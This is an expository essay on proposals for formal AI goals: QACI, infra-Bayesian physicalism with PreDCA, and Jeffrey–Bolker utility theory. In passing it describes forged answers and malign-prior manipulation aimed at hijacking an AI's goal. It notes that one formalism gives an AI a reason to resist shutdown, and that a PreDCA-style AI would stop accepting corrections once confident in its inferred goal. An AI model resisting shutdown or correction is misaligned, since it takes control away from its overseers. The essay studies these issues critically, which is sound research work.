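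The claim is partly convincing. A string matches exactly or not at all, so nobody has to decide borderline cases. The AI also has no reason to fill the world with copies of the string, because the file only marks a place in the past. It would have a reason under Slepnev's proposal, where the goal is to raise a string's probability. But a universe contains the string only relative to a program that reads it, and the string does not determine that program. Leake therefore avoids the difficulty of defining an object, but it is now difficult to show that the right f and g have most of the weight.

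### False matches

Leake distinguishes accidental false matches from those that somebody has arranged. An accidental match occurs when f happens to read the right string out of unrelated matter, and Leake hopes that the effects of these matches average out. Suppose the right location has a weight of 0.01 and scores a good action 1 and a bad action 0. Suppose also that there are a thousand accidental matches with a weight of 0.0001 each, which together have ten times the weight of the right location, and that each scores every action 0 or 1 at random. The bad action then scores higher than the good one only about four times in a million. But the AI searches an enormous number of actions for the highest score, so if good actions are rare enough, the winner may be a bad one that happens to score well on the accidental matches.

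An adversary who controls the thousand matches can make them all favour the same action, which then wins easily. An AI that appears after the interval could fill its surroundings with forged answers, and distant civilisations could do the same, much as they might manipulate the universal prior in Christiano's definition. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes an earlier version that searched for the person anywhere in the world, including the future, and lists such forgery as one of the ways it could fail. The later formula therefore gives preference to the matches closest in time and places the question between the two observations. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average of the scoring functions with a bargaining rule called Rose, which is meant to make threats less effective.

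Leake is unsure whether the observations are enough, and has asked for help from people who know more physics. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum process occurs in some branch of the universe, so aliens who generate n random quantum bits produce our exact file in a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of their branches. If our file came from the same kind of process, it also exists in only a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of our branches, so making it longer gives us no advantage. The observations help more because the aliens would have to forge them too.

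A program that can compute the signature H can interpret a blank stretch of memory as any signed answer. Leake and Persson therefore require H to take longer to compute than the correct f and g have time to run, while people must still be able to compute it. But f has to process the description of a whole universe. Unless it can skip almost all of that description, it already takes more steps than any computer inside the universe could perform. Leake and Persson list the conditions on H but don't construct a function that meets them, and they hope to replace H with a formal rule.

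### The weights on universes and moments

The formula needs a weight for every universe and every moment in it. Leake and Persson model physics with a universal quantum computer and give its nth step a weight proportional to 1/(n + 1)². At step one million this is about 10⁻¹², while a weight that halved at every step would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Leake thinks an exponentially small weight amounts to not existing, and wants our universe to count even though it takes a very long time to compute. Leake chose the exponent 2 because it is simple and works, though other exponents would also give a finite total.

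The choice affects who has influence. If our universe reaches the present after 10¹⁰⁰ steps and a simpler one produces intelligent life after 10³⁰, this factor alone favours the simpler universe by 10¹⁴⁰ to 1. To outweigh that advantage, the observations have to be much harder to find in the simpler universe. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* also warns that arbitrary details of how one encodes programs could determine most of the result. It suggests asking the person to compare two actions in both orders, and counting a preference only if the two replies agree.

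### What it means to replace the file

The goal depends on what would have happened if the file had contained q′, but in a universe with only one history, the file never contains q′. In the quantum computer that Leake and Persson describe, a state the universe never reaches has no weight and no futures. The definition therefore needs a universe with many branches. If a quantum process generated the file, some branch contains q′ instead and shares our past up to that moment. Running that branch forward is a sensible interpretation of the counterfactual.

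The formula does not guarantee that f and g find this branch. Suppose the computer has already made a copy of the file. A simple g might change the original and leave the copy alone, but the original and the copy disagree only in branches with very little weight. A more complex g changes both. The formula balances the simplicity of the programs against the shared past, and nobody has shown that the intended pair scores best.

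This problem is narrower than the problem of logical counterfactuals for proof-based agents, because the definition changes only some physical data and the laws of the universe determine the rest.

### Guessing what the formula says

No computer could evaluate Score, so the AI would have to estimate it, just as it would have to estimate Christiano's U(). Leake compares this to guessing whether a boy is thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Anyone who knows the boy can guess, although calculating the answer would mean simulating the universe from its beginning.

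*The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) defends the approach along the same lines. A sufficiently advanced AI will learn what people value in any case, as part of its model of the world. The goal only has to refer to those values, and the AI will notice that an intractable formula mostly reduces to them. The post also accepts that if the formula refers to something else, the AI will notice that too and pursue it.

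The argument is plausible for an AI far above human level, but it barely addresses weaker ones. A reader of the 2024 post asked what stops the AI from making a catastrophic mistake while it is still too limited to understand its goal. The reply suggested adapting the Hippocratic principle to QACI, but did not explain how. A commenter on Leake's dialogue thought that the AI would have to be strongly superintelligent for the scheme to work at all, and preferred a system whose capability designers could increase gradually. Orthogonal answers that a score for actions allows modest ones, so a weaker AI could return written advice on how to reduce the danger from AI.

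### The person who receives the question

The person will know that the interval is hypothetical, because a random file almost never contains a readable question. A character in Leake's dialogue worries that knowing this could drive someone mad. Another replies that some people understand the situation well enough to act correctly in it. If so, the designers should choose such a person.

The person's values are harder to check. The reader who asked about mistakes also asked whether Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency exchange founder convicted of fraud, and Mao Zedong had bad values, or good values and poor judgement. The 2024 post's author was 60% confident that nearly everyone would reach almost the same values if they were rational enough and had a good enough decision theory. The reader would not trust even their own extrapolated values, because someone given control of the universe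 may not want what they wanted in ordinary life. They preferred to have the AI follow a social process that most people have reason to trust. QACI could accommodate this only if the person in the interval decided to set up such a process.

The rest of the world also continues during the hypothetical week, and Leake's list of open problems includes the possibility that somebody launches a dangerous AI in that time. Every query restarts the same week, so the danger does not grow simply because time passes, but the notes from earlier queries could contain increasingly powerful software.

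### The AI that accepts a formal goal

Leake's formalisation ends with the expression AI(Score) but gives no method for building this AI. The AI must care only about the score of its output. It must also be able to affect the world only through that output, since it could otherwise seize computers to improve its guess. Leake keeps work on how to build such an AI private, because Leake thinks that publishing a way to make an AI pursue a coherent goal before a safe goal exists would kill everyone. This secrecy may be prudent, but it means that outsiders can't judge whether Orthogonal has made any progress on building the AI.

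Current AI systems have no place to insert a formula as their goal. Their behaviour results from training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well. A language model can read and discuss the definition of QACI, but this doesn't make it choose every action by its estimate of Score. Orthogonal agrees that current systems are not agents with a coherent goal. It expects continued progress along present lines to produce an agent with a coherent goal that nobody chose, and wants to design a different kind of system, perhaps with current AI as a component or a tool. It doubts that its plan would succeed in even half of possible futures, and perhaps not in a tenth. *state of my alignment research and what needs work* calls the general plan clear but says many implementation details are missing.

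In the discussion of the 2024 post, a reader asked how reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its outputs, would fit into the scheme. The author did not know how Leake planned to train the AI, but expected something closer to reinforcement learning than to imitation of examples. Another participant said that QACI's supporters study which goal is safe, not how to make an AI pursue it. They also pointed out that an AI able to guess correctly about simulated universes could do the same about nanotechnology, so a method for making an AI pursue the goal would be dangerous no matter who had it.

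A formal goal might still be useful for trained systems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a research plan that aims to describe the algorithms inside a model while developers train it. The plan also requires a mathematically well-defined function that scores the model's outputs or states of the world, which can be slow and impractical. Leake's Score has the right form, since it assigns a number to each possible action. But to train on it, developers would need a way to estimate the score of particular actions, and the training would reward actions with high estimates even when those estimates were wrong.

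## Kosoy's preferences over which computations are running

Leake's formula searches a universe for one file, and the result depends on which programs may read that universe and how simple they are. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel try to avoid using such programs. They give an agent preferences about which computations the universe runs and what those computations return. The agent is itself one of these computations.

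### An agent without a privileged viewpoint

Most models of a learning agent, including AIXI, place the agent outside its environment. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations from it. Kosoy and Appel call such agents Cartesian. The agent's camera doesn't appear in the laws of physics, so a Cartesian hypothesis needs extra "bridge rules" that translate, for example, a quantum state into pixel values and the agent's commands into physical effects.

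These bridge rules probably take more bits to describe than the laws of physics. Before it has any data, a Cartesian agent considers the hypothesis that it is a random clump of dust in outer space about as plausible as the hypothesis that it is a robot, because the two bridge rules are about equally long. A predictor based on the universal prior would still learn these rules after relatively few mistakes, but Kosoy and Appel point out that practical algorithms can need far more data. For example, an agent trying to find a 20-bit password may need about a million guesses if it learns only whether each guess is right.

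Cartesian agents also give their own observations too much importance. An agent that describes the world in pixels takes the hypothesis "if every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change" seriously, because it is short in those terms. The same hypothesis is extremely complicated in terms of particles and fields, because a camera is a complicated object with no special role in physics. Covering the camera should therefore not make anyone doubt physics. A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it gives no extra weight to a theory, such as evolution, for explaining how it came to exist.

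Bridge rules also help the manipulators inside the universal prior, because a simulation with an easily read output is a simpler hypothesis than the truth. Kosoy and Appel accept that such attacks remain possible against their agent, but argue that without the added complexity of bridge rules, the false hypotheses are no longer overwhelmingly more likely than the true one.

### Reasoning with sets of probabilities

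A Bayesian agent has one probability distribution and picks the action with the lowest expected loss, where loss is negative utility. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of distributions and treats none as more likely than the others. It picks the action whose worst expected loss across the set is lowest.

Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. Leaving its umbrella at home means a loss of 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, while carrying it always means a loss of 5. The worst expected loss is 6 without the umbrella and 5 with it, so the agent carries it. A Bayesian agent that settled on 40% would expect a loss of 4 without the umbrella, so it would leave it at home.

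Kosoy argues that an agent inside the universe needs such sets because it cannot hold a complete description of something larger than itself. None of its exact hypotheses can therefore be true, but a set of distributions can describe the part of the world the agent understands and leave the rest open.

### Output tables and physical states

The theory starts with a finite set of programs. An output table lists one output for every program, and Γ is the set of all possible tables. Only one table is mathematically correct, but the agent doesn't know which. If there are two programs, P and Q, and each returns 0 or 1, Γ contains the four tables 00, 01, 10 and 11.

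Each hypothesis also has a set Φ of possible physical states, such as the possible histories of a grid of cells. The hypothesis itself, Θ, is a set of probability distributions over pairs of an output table and a physical state, so it can express how physics depends on mathematics. For example, if the universe is a cellular automaton, the hypothesis pairs each history with the tables that correctly state how the automaton evolves.

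Kosoy and Appel specify which programs the universe runs by adding a set of tables, α, which contains every table that the physical world does not rule out. The universe runs a program if all the tables in α agree on its output.

| Tables in α | What the physical world settles |
|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | Nothing |
| 00, 01 | P returns 0 |
| 00 | P and Q both return 0 |
| 00, 11 | P and Q return the same output, but not which one |

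In the last row, the physical world contains a fact about the two programs without fully running either of them. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), an essay that revises the theory, uses 7 × 9 to illustrate how little it takes for a computation to run. The universe computes this product if somebody types it into a working calculator, works it out in their head or arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

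### The bridge transform

The agent's hypothesis Θ covers only tables and physical states, so the agent has to work out α. It does this with the bridge transform, which takes Θ and returns a set of distributions over triples (y, α, x), where y is the correct table and x is the physical state. A distribution belongs to this set if it passes two tests.

1. Every triple with a positive probability has y in α, so the physical world never rules out the correct table.
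2. Take any rule that replaces tables with other tables and apply it to y in every triple. Discard the triples whose new table is not in α, then ignore α. The result must still belong to Θ.

Under the second test, we can change a program's output freely as long as the change doesn't contradict anything the physical world determines. Discarding triples can leave a total probability below 1, so the theory allows such distributions throughout.

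One example is a universe with one program and one lamp. The agent has no idea whether the program returns 0 or 1, but it knows how likely the lamp is to be red in each case. Let d be the difference between these two probabilities. (For more than two physical states, d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.) Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program is not running can be at most 1 − d.

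| Lamp | Chance of red if the output is 1 | Chance of red if the output is 0 | d | Maximum probability that the program is not running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Partly depends on the output | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ignores the output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The 0.4 in the middle row follows from the second test. When the output is 1, the triples in which the program is not running, so that α contains both tables, must still fit the hypothesis if we replace the 1 with 0. These triples can therefore include a red lamp with a probability of at most 0.3, the lower of 0.9 and 0.3, and a green lamp with a probability of at most 0.1, the lower of 0.1 and 0.7, for a total of at most 0.4. The lamp behaves as if it ignores the program 40% of the time and shows the output the other 60%.

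This works only if the agent is uncertain about the output. If its hypothesis already fixes the output at 0, replacing 0 with 1 never fits the hypothesis, so the program counts as running whatever the lamp does. Kosoy explains that with ordinary probability distributions, more or less every program would count as running all the time. For example, she says the universe would always count as running 2 + 2.

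This seems to make it a matter of opinion which programs run, because the answer depends on what the agent already believes. To address this, Kosoy and Appel suggest that an agent that has learned a mathematical fact stores it in its memory, which is part of the physical universe, so the universe really does contain the fact. A second agent who knows this should agree. They have not proved that two agents will always agree, although an AI and its user would need to agree to minimise the same loss.

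### A loss function that survives new physics

Each hypothesis has its own set Φ of physical states, so an agent whose goal refers to those states would face an ontological crisis whenever it switched hypotheses. A map from every Φ to one fixed vocabulary of value, like the maps de Blanc's program searched for, would avoid this, but Kosoy and Appel regard it as another bridge rule with the same faults. For example, the agent would have to take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of nature doubles if all paperclips are red.

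Their agent instead applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, drops the physical state, and averages the results according to its prior. The result concerns only pairs (y, α), which have the same form whether the physics describes atoms, quantum fields or cells on a grid, so designers can define a loss L(y, α) without a list of physical laws. When a reader asked how the right vocabulary for values is found in the theory, Kosoy replied that these pairs are simply asserted to be the right vocabulary, and that the theory then provides ways to translate other goals into it.

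For gliders, the translation uses the program that computes the next state of the Game of Life. A stretch of the game's history is real if the universe runs this program on all the cells that the stretch depends on. The agent takes the real stretch with the lowest loss and assumes the worst about everything beyond it. Unlike Kosoy's 2015 glider construction, this one doesn't need to encode histories as bits. Another difference is that a second identical copy of a game adds nothing, because α records only whether the universe settles a fact.

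For a goal about diamonds, designers similarly define diamonds in some theory of physics, and the agent checks whether the universe runs the computations that simulate that theory. Kosoy and Appel do not know how to do this for a theory that involves chance. The method also requires real diamonds to determine the exact outputs of the simulation, and it is far from obvious that they do if the designers use an approximate theory such as classical physics. For human goals, Kosoy and Appel imagine a loss function based on the "theory of people" implicit in our brains. Nobody has written down that theory or the innate model that Kosoy suggested in 2015.

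### How the agent's choice enters

The agent's own program, G, is one of the programs in the tables, with an entry for each history of actions and observations it might receive. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the pairs (y, α) in which G's outputs match the policy:

Loss(policy) = the largest expected value of L(y, α), over all remaining distributions

In Newcomb's problem, for example, a good hypothesis pairs tables where G takes only the opaque box with physical states where that box is full. The agent compares policies by restricting the hypothesis first to those tables and then to the tables where G takes both boxes. Neither restriction produces a contradiction, because the hypothesis leaves G's output open, so the theory avoids the logical counterfactuals that cause trouble for agents that reason by proof. But the agent still needs a hypothesis that correctly links the box's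 contents to G's output.

Kosoy and Appel depart from UDT by having their agent check G's output only on histories that are real memories, meaning that the universe has run G on every earlier part of the history. Otherwise the agent would have to take responsibility for copies of itself with fake memories, and an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. They call this definition tentative because they have proved little that supports it.

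They also find that the theory gives the usual answers for an agent that really is outside its environment, provided that nobody simulates the agent in situations it never meets. If somebody does, as Omega might in a counterfactual mugging, an agent that cares about its own experiences counts the simulated experiences among them.

### Why more computation never counts as worse

The one-program example puts an upper limit on the probability that the program is not running, but no upper limit on the probability that it is running. Even if the lamp ignores the output, the universe might have some small, undiscovered feature that depends on the program. The bridge transform therefore never rules out that additional programs are running. Since the agent prepares for the worst case, it acts as if they are running whenever their running would increase its loss.

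Suppose one program simulates a good life and another simulates a life of torture. The designers want a loss of −10 for the good life, 10 for the torture and 0 if neither runs. Each row of the table lists the programs the agent knows are running. The agent acts on the highest loss in that row or any row with more programs.

| Programs known to be running | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
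|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10 |
| Good life | −10 | 0 |
| Torture | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The last column never increases when a program is added. Kosoy and Appel prove that the same is true for any loss function and call this the monotonicity principle. So the agent can want a program to run, but cannot want one not to run.

The agent in the table still prefers a good life to torture, so it would replace the torture with a good life if it could. But it gains nothing by stopping the torture if nothing replaces it, or if the good life is already running somewhere. Someone who wants to prevent suffering cares about both cases.

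According to Kosoy, such an agent always ranks the destruction of the universe as the worst possible outcome, and never considers things worse because another, disconnected world has been created. An agent that cares only about its own experiences ranks death last. Kosoy and Appel define the loss of such an agent as the loss of its best-off copy. If two copies end with losses of 2 and 7, the agent's loss is 2. If the agent's only copy stops after one day, when its final loss could still have been anything from 1 to 9, the agent's loss is 9. Kosoy and Appel note that this gives the agent a reason to resist being shut down.

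### Replies to the conflict with human values

Kosoy and Appel call this odd, since people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They offer four responses, ranked roughly from most to least plausible.

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people are not perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make them so, and it took centuries for people to stop regarding human minds as special in the universe. A separate theory would then have to describe Cartesian agents who live in a physicalist universe.
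- The formalism is wrong. One could keep only the distributions in which as few programs as possible are running. Kosoy and Appel expected this change to damage the agent's ability to learn.
- Nobody can be certain that death is the end. An agent that gives some probability to an afterlife doesn't rank death as the worst outcome, so people who prefer death to torture may have a prior that is biased against believing in death.
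- The principle is correct, and people should accept its consequences.

The afterlife response can reproduce the choices of someone who would rather die than suffer, but only by attributing to them a belief they may reject. The response about imperfect physicalists seems more natural, but if people's values don't fit the theory, an AI built on it needs some other way to represent those values.

Kosoy and Appel also argue that the mismatch might do little harm in practice. They imagine an AI that learns its user's loss function for a cellular automaton and acts on the version that satisfies monotonicity. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and a worse future, but if those are its only options, something has already gone terribly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some bad, although it would usually have no incentive to do so.

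They give an exception themselves. An AI that serves several users might create a separate world for each of them, and Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob. Under monotonicity, each bad world would count as harmless as long as a good one also existed. The exception is serious because a powerful AI is likely to have to compromise between many people's wishes. In a review of the post a year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

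### Removing the requirement

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the requirement by developing the second response. The essay credits Kosoy with the mathematics. It calls the original bridge transform "liberal" and defines a "conservative" one. The conservative transform starts with the distributions that leave as many tables open as the hypothesis allows, then adds whatever others are needed to satisfy the rule that an agent cannot be sure of a program's output unless the universe runs the program. An agent that allows for a universe in which nothing has computed 7 × 9 must also allow for the answer being 16 or 42.

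In the example where the lamp does not depend on the program, the program counts as not running under the conservative transform. Designers can now assign a loss of 10 to running a program that simulates torture and 0 to not running it, and the agent will act on these losses. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to evaluate outcomes solely by how well the best-off copy does.

The agent can also care about what happens inside its own computations. Researchers call the harm an AI might do by simulating a suffering person in detail while it thinks "mindcrime". A physicalist agent treats a person simulated in its own processor like any other person, so it has a reason to estimate how someone would react without running the full simulation. According to the essay, avoiding mindcrime too strictly may keep the agent from learning, and designers may have to exempt computations on a single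 trusted computer, which would give up part of this protection.

The repair loses a property of the liberal transform, under which learning something can only narrow down which programs might be running. The essay's counterexample for the conservative transform is a universe with one physical state and one program that returns 1 or 2. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program is definitely not running, since nothing physical could depend on it. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is definitely running, which it had previously ruled out.

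In 2021 Kosoy and Appel predicted that losing this property would harm learning, and it is still unclear whether they were right. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Such a theory would provide regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy has suggested that physicalist agents should mainly aim to learn mathematics. Experiments on the physical world can have irreversible effects, but an agent with enough computing power can learn what programs return, as long as running them has no side effects.

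Other parts of the theory are also unfinished. The 2021 version covers only finite sets of programs and states, and it describes physical states with probabilities, which suits classical physics better than quantum physics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* outlines an extension to quantum physics but calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

### PreDCA

An AI can also use the theory to find the person it should serve. Within a year of the original post, Kosoy proposed a method called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI identifies the agents that could have prevented its existence, decides which of them is its user, and adopts that user's goal.

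It starts with the programs that are running according to each of its hypotheses. To find out which of them are agents, it compares each program G with random policies. For a utility function U, let q be the fraction of random policies that achieve at least as much utility as G does. The program's measured intelligence is

g = −log₂ q

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as G, then g is 10 bits. The AI then subtracts K(U), the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function, from g. The probability that G has the goal U is proportional to 2 to the power of g − K(U), so the best candidates are simple goals that the program achieves unusually well. For example, if only one random policy in 2⁸⁰ is as good as a certain program at fetching coffee, and this goal takes 50 bits to describe, then g − K(U) is 30. A table achieves the goal of being exactly that table extremely well, but the goal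 takes so many bits to describe that the table doesn't count as an agent.

One reader worried that the formula would give everyone the same useless goal of acting exactly as they do. For example, a 500-bit program might make 10,000 yes-or-no decisions. If random policies come from coin flips, only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ matches the program exactly. The useless goal then has a g of 10,000 and a complexity of about 500, so its score is about 9,500. The problem largely disappears if the random policies come from random programs, as Kosoy and Appel recommend. The chance of an exact match is then at least about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, so g is at most about 500 and the score is close to 0.

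An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have prevented the AI's program from running by following some policy. The programmer is a precursor because she could have refused to write the program, and so is her grandmother, who could have decided not to have children. To single out the user, Kosoy suggests choosing the nearest precursor. The AI would measure nearness by how much its actions reveal about each precursor's later observations, and the person reading its screen should score highest. As in QACI, the AI serves the user as they were before its launch, so it gains nothing by changing what they want.

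An alien civilisation that runs the AI in a simulation is also a precursor, since it could have chosen not to run the AI. PreDCA therefore has the AI discard any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. This rule is meant to protect the AI from the manipulators in its prior.

One of Kosoy's main concerns is that the definition of a precursor may have serious holes. For example, if a hypothesis specifies that the programmer writes the AI, none of its distributions cover the case where she does not, so the test gives no result. Kosoy proposes using vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the programmer's decision open, but has not shown that this always identifies the right people.

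The AI also needs a classifier that can tell humans from aliens in any universe it considers possible. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building one, because that would require knowledge outside computer science, such as a rough model of the human brain. If the classifier rejected the real user, the AI would discard the true hypothesis.

Kosoy has suggested that the AI might not need to filter out malign hypotheses. Two agents that share a universe, see what the other sees and start with similar priors may always reach compatible beliefs. If so, the AI could not come to believe in a simulation that its user had no reason to believe in. This is a conjecture, and the two agents may also need to have similar goals. That would make the argument circular, because the method is meant to give the AI the user's goal.

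PreDCA also inherits the monotonicity problem. Under the liberal bridge transform, the AI cannot attribute to the user a preference that some computation not run, so it would have to explain the user's efforts to prevent suffering in some other way. The conservative transform removes this restriction. Kosoy has since developed PreDCA further under the name Physicalist Superimitation, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes as a proposed solution to the alignment problem.

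Even if every part worked, the AI would stop deferring to its users once it was confident it had identified them and their goals. It would then accept a correction only if doing so served the goal it had inferred, so an error in the inference could become permanent. Kosoy thinks powerful tools for examining the AI's reasoning could reduce this danger by letting people check which user and goal it had settled on.

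## The case against utility functions over whole worlds

Dai's utility function takes as input a complete execution history of every program on its list, and Kosoy's loss function takes an output for every program in its tables. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues that a rational agent can have preferences without a complete description of anything. He calls his case orthodox because he keeps expected utility theory and changes only what utilities are assigned to.

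### The view that Demski attacks

Demski calls his target "reductive utility". It combines three claims.

- A possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, stated in terms of some basic stuff such as quarks or strings.
- An agent's preferences are a utility function from worlds to numbers.
- A program can compute this function. It reads a world as an infinite string of bits, prints the utility to any accuracy we ask for, and halts.

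The first two claims tie the agent to one basic vocabulary. Designers who care about beauty or consciousness have to write detectors for them that work on quarks, because the utility function receives nothing else. If physicists replace quarks with something more fundamental, the agent faces an ontological crisis. The view also leaves little room for moral uncertainty, because an agent that knew every physical fact about a world would have no doubt about how good that world is.

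The third claim excludes some preferences that seem reasonable. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write each history as an endless string of 0s, with a 1 on the day of the press if there is one. If a program prints −10 and halts after reading a million 0s, it will also print −10 when the first 1 comes one place later, where the correct answer is 10. If it never halts on a string of 0s, it gives no answer for the history without a press. So no program computes this utility function.

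Supporters of reductive utility may welcome this result, since the button goal leads to the procrastination paradox. Demski thinks the preference may be legitimate, and he doesn't want a theory of rationality to rule out things people want.

He later admitted to setting up a "false dichotomy". Someone could accept utility functions over worlds and still reject the third claim. He had wanted to argue that both beliefs and utilities can apply directly to events, and that this makes uncomputable functions over worlds look less strange.

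### Events without worlds

Demski's alternative is the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It starts with events, such as "it rains" or "I press the button", which the agent can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Every event the agent considers possible has a probability P and a utility U. The agent's own acts are events too, and differ from the others only in that the agent can make them true.

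The utilities have to satisfy an averaging condition. If X and Y cannot both happen, then

U(X or Y) = [P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Suppose a factory will make steel paperclips, which the agent values at 8, with probability 0.3, or plastic ones, which the agent values at 4, with probability 0.1. The event "the factory makes paperclips" then has a utility of (2.4 + 0.4) / 0.4 = 7. If the agent hears that steel is scarce and lowers the probability of steel paperclips to 0.1, the event's utility falls to 6, although the agent likes each kind of paperclip as much as before. The theory therefore has no separate notions of utility and expected utility.

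The agent can also split an event further. If shiny steel clips have a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 9, and dull ones a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 6, the weighted average is (1.8 + 0.6) / 0.3 = 8, which matches the utility of the original event. Bolker's theorem assumes that the agent can split every event in this way, for instance by the result of another coin toss. This assumption rules out complete worlds, since a complete world would be an event that can't be split. The agent only needs to keep its probabilities and utilities consistent whenever it adds detail.

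This makes an ontological crisis less severe. An agent that has never heard of quarks can still value steel paperclips at 8. When it learns about quarks, it adds events about them and works out how likely a steel paperclip is given each one. Demski says tables and quarks then have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience.

The theory also handles the button example. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second, and so on. If p is the probability that it ever presses the button, its utility is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, which starts at 0. After one day without a press, p falls to 1/3 and the utility to about −3.3. After ten days, p is 1/1,025 and the utility is about −9.98. The agent never has to evaluate an infinite history. Since pressing now is worth 10, it presses at once.

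Bolker's theorem derives probabilities and utilities from preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it applies to an agent that ranks all the events consistently, never ranks "X or Y" above both X and Y or below both, and meets two further conditions, continuity and impartiality. Impartiality is in effect a test for equal probability. Suppose the agent likes X and Y equally, and we join a better event Z to each. If the agent is indifferent between "X or Z" and "Y or Z", X and Y must be equally probable, because Z would have more weight in the average when joined to a less probable event. Jeffrey admitted that he included impartiality because the theorem needs it.

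The preferences don't determine a single pair of P and U. For example, suppose A has probability 0.4 and utility 1, and its opposite, B, has probability 0.6 and utility −2/3. Probability times utility is 0.4 for A and −0.4 for B. Adding half of each product to the event's probability gives new probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and dividing the products by these gives new utilities of 2/3 and −1. Treating every other event the same way leaves the ranking of all events unchanged, as long as no utility is so low that a probability becomes negative. But A has gone from less probable than B to more probable.

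The same preferences can fit different combinations of beliefs and values. This is a problem for economists who want to infer beliefs from choices. It matters less to AI designers, who can specify the probabilities directly. It also gives some support to Dai's suggestion that the weights on possible worlds express how much an agent cares about them.

### The 2025 comparison with Savage

The best-known rival is the theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage separates states, which are outside the agent's control, from outcomes, which the agent cares about. An act is a function f that assigns an outcome to each state s, and its expected utility is

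U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

Savage's axioms determine the probabilities uniquely, but only if the agent has preferences over every act, meaning every function from states to outcomes. In the encyclopedia's example, lemonade is better on hot days than on cold ones, so an outcome must include the weather, as in "lemonade in hot weather". If the choice is between lemonade and cocoa, there are two states, four outcomes and 16 acts. Twelve of the acts are contradictory, such as one that provides lemonade in hot weather when it is cold.

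The economist Dietrich describes another widely recognised problem with Savage's theory. It relies on stable concepts of states and outcomes, but a real agent's concepts can change. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* adds a technical objection for theories with infinitely many states. If we can number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, Savage's axioms give each one a probability of zero. An act worth 1/n in state n is better in every state than an act that is always worth nothing, yet both have an expected utility of 0.

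In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) compare Savage's theory with the Jeffrey–Bolker theory as descriptions of an agent that is part of the physical world. They set two requirements. "Richness" means that the theory covers every proposition the agent can consider, including "I will press the button". "Austerity" means that the agent never has to rank things it is certain cannot happen. Savage's theory meets neither requirement, because it gives the agent no probabilities for its own acts and makes it rank absurd ones, such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin toss. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory meets both requirements.

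A reader defended Savage by arguing that one can stretch the meanings of "state" and "act" to include the agent, and that Jeffrey and Bolker's approach requires much more structured information from the agent. Other readers questioned the requirements themselves.

An austere agent, which removes every event it is certain won't happen, has trouble with counterfactuals. It refuses to pay in a counterfactual mugging, like any agent that updates on the coin, and once it is certain of its own choice, it has no utility for the alternatives. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* replies that regret about past choices is often a lesson for future ones. Someone who enters an empty room and thinks "I should have chosen the other door" may be learning which door to choose next time. This reply works for repeated choices, but the reader who raised the problem was worried about counterfactual muggings,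 where the gain depends on a coin landing the other way.

Richness can also go wrong when an event depends on the agent's beliefs. One reader imagined a person who wakes on seven days and each time picks one of two envelopes, then forgets the choice. On the first day, $100 is in a random envelope. On every later day, it is in the one the person did not pick the day before. The person cannot randomise, so they reason the same way and pick the same envelope every day. If they give each envelope a 50% chance, they expect to win $350 in total, but they can win only on the first day, so they average $50. If they decide that the other envelope is more likely, they pick that one every day and again can win only on the first day. Herrmann and his co-authors accept that some cases of this kind may have no stable set of beliefs.

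The Jeffrey–Bolker theory is presented as a starting point, not as a solution to every problem for agents with preferences over mathematical structures. It also doesn't settle how an agent should choose. The agent can pick the act with the highest utility, as in evidential decision theory, or add a causal rule. It still has to work out how its choice affects its mathematical domain.

### Utilities that change as the agent reasons

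The Jeffrey–Bolker conditions apply to all events at once, including mathematical statements that the agent has not worked out. Demski therefore prefers a version based on logical induction, in which the agent may revise its expectations in any way, as long as no efficient trader can exploit them for unlimited profit.

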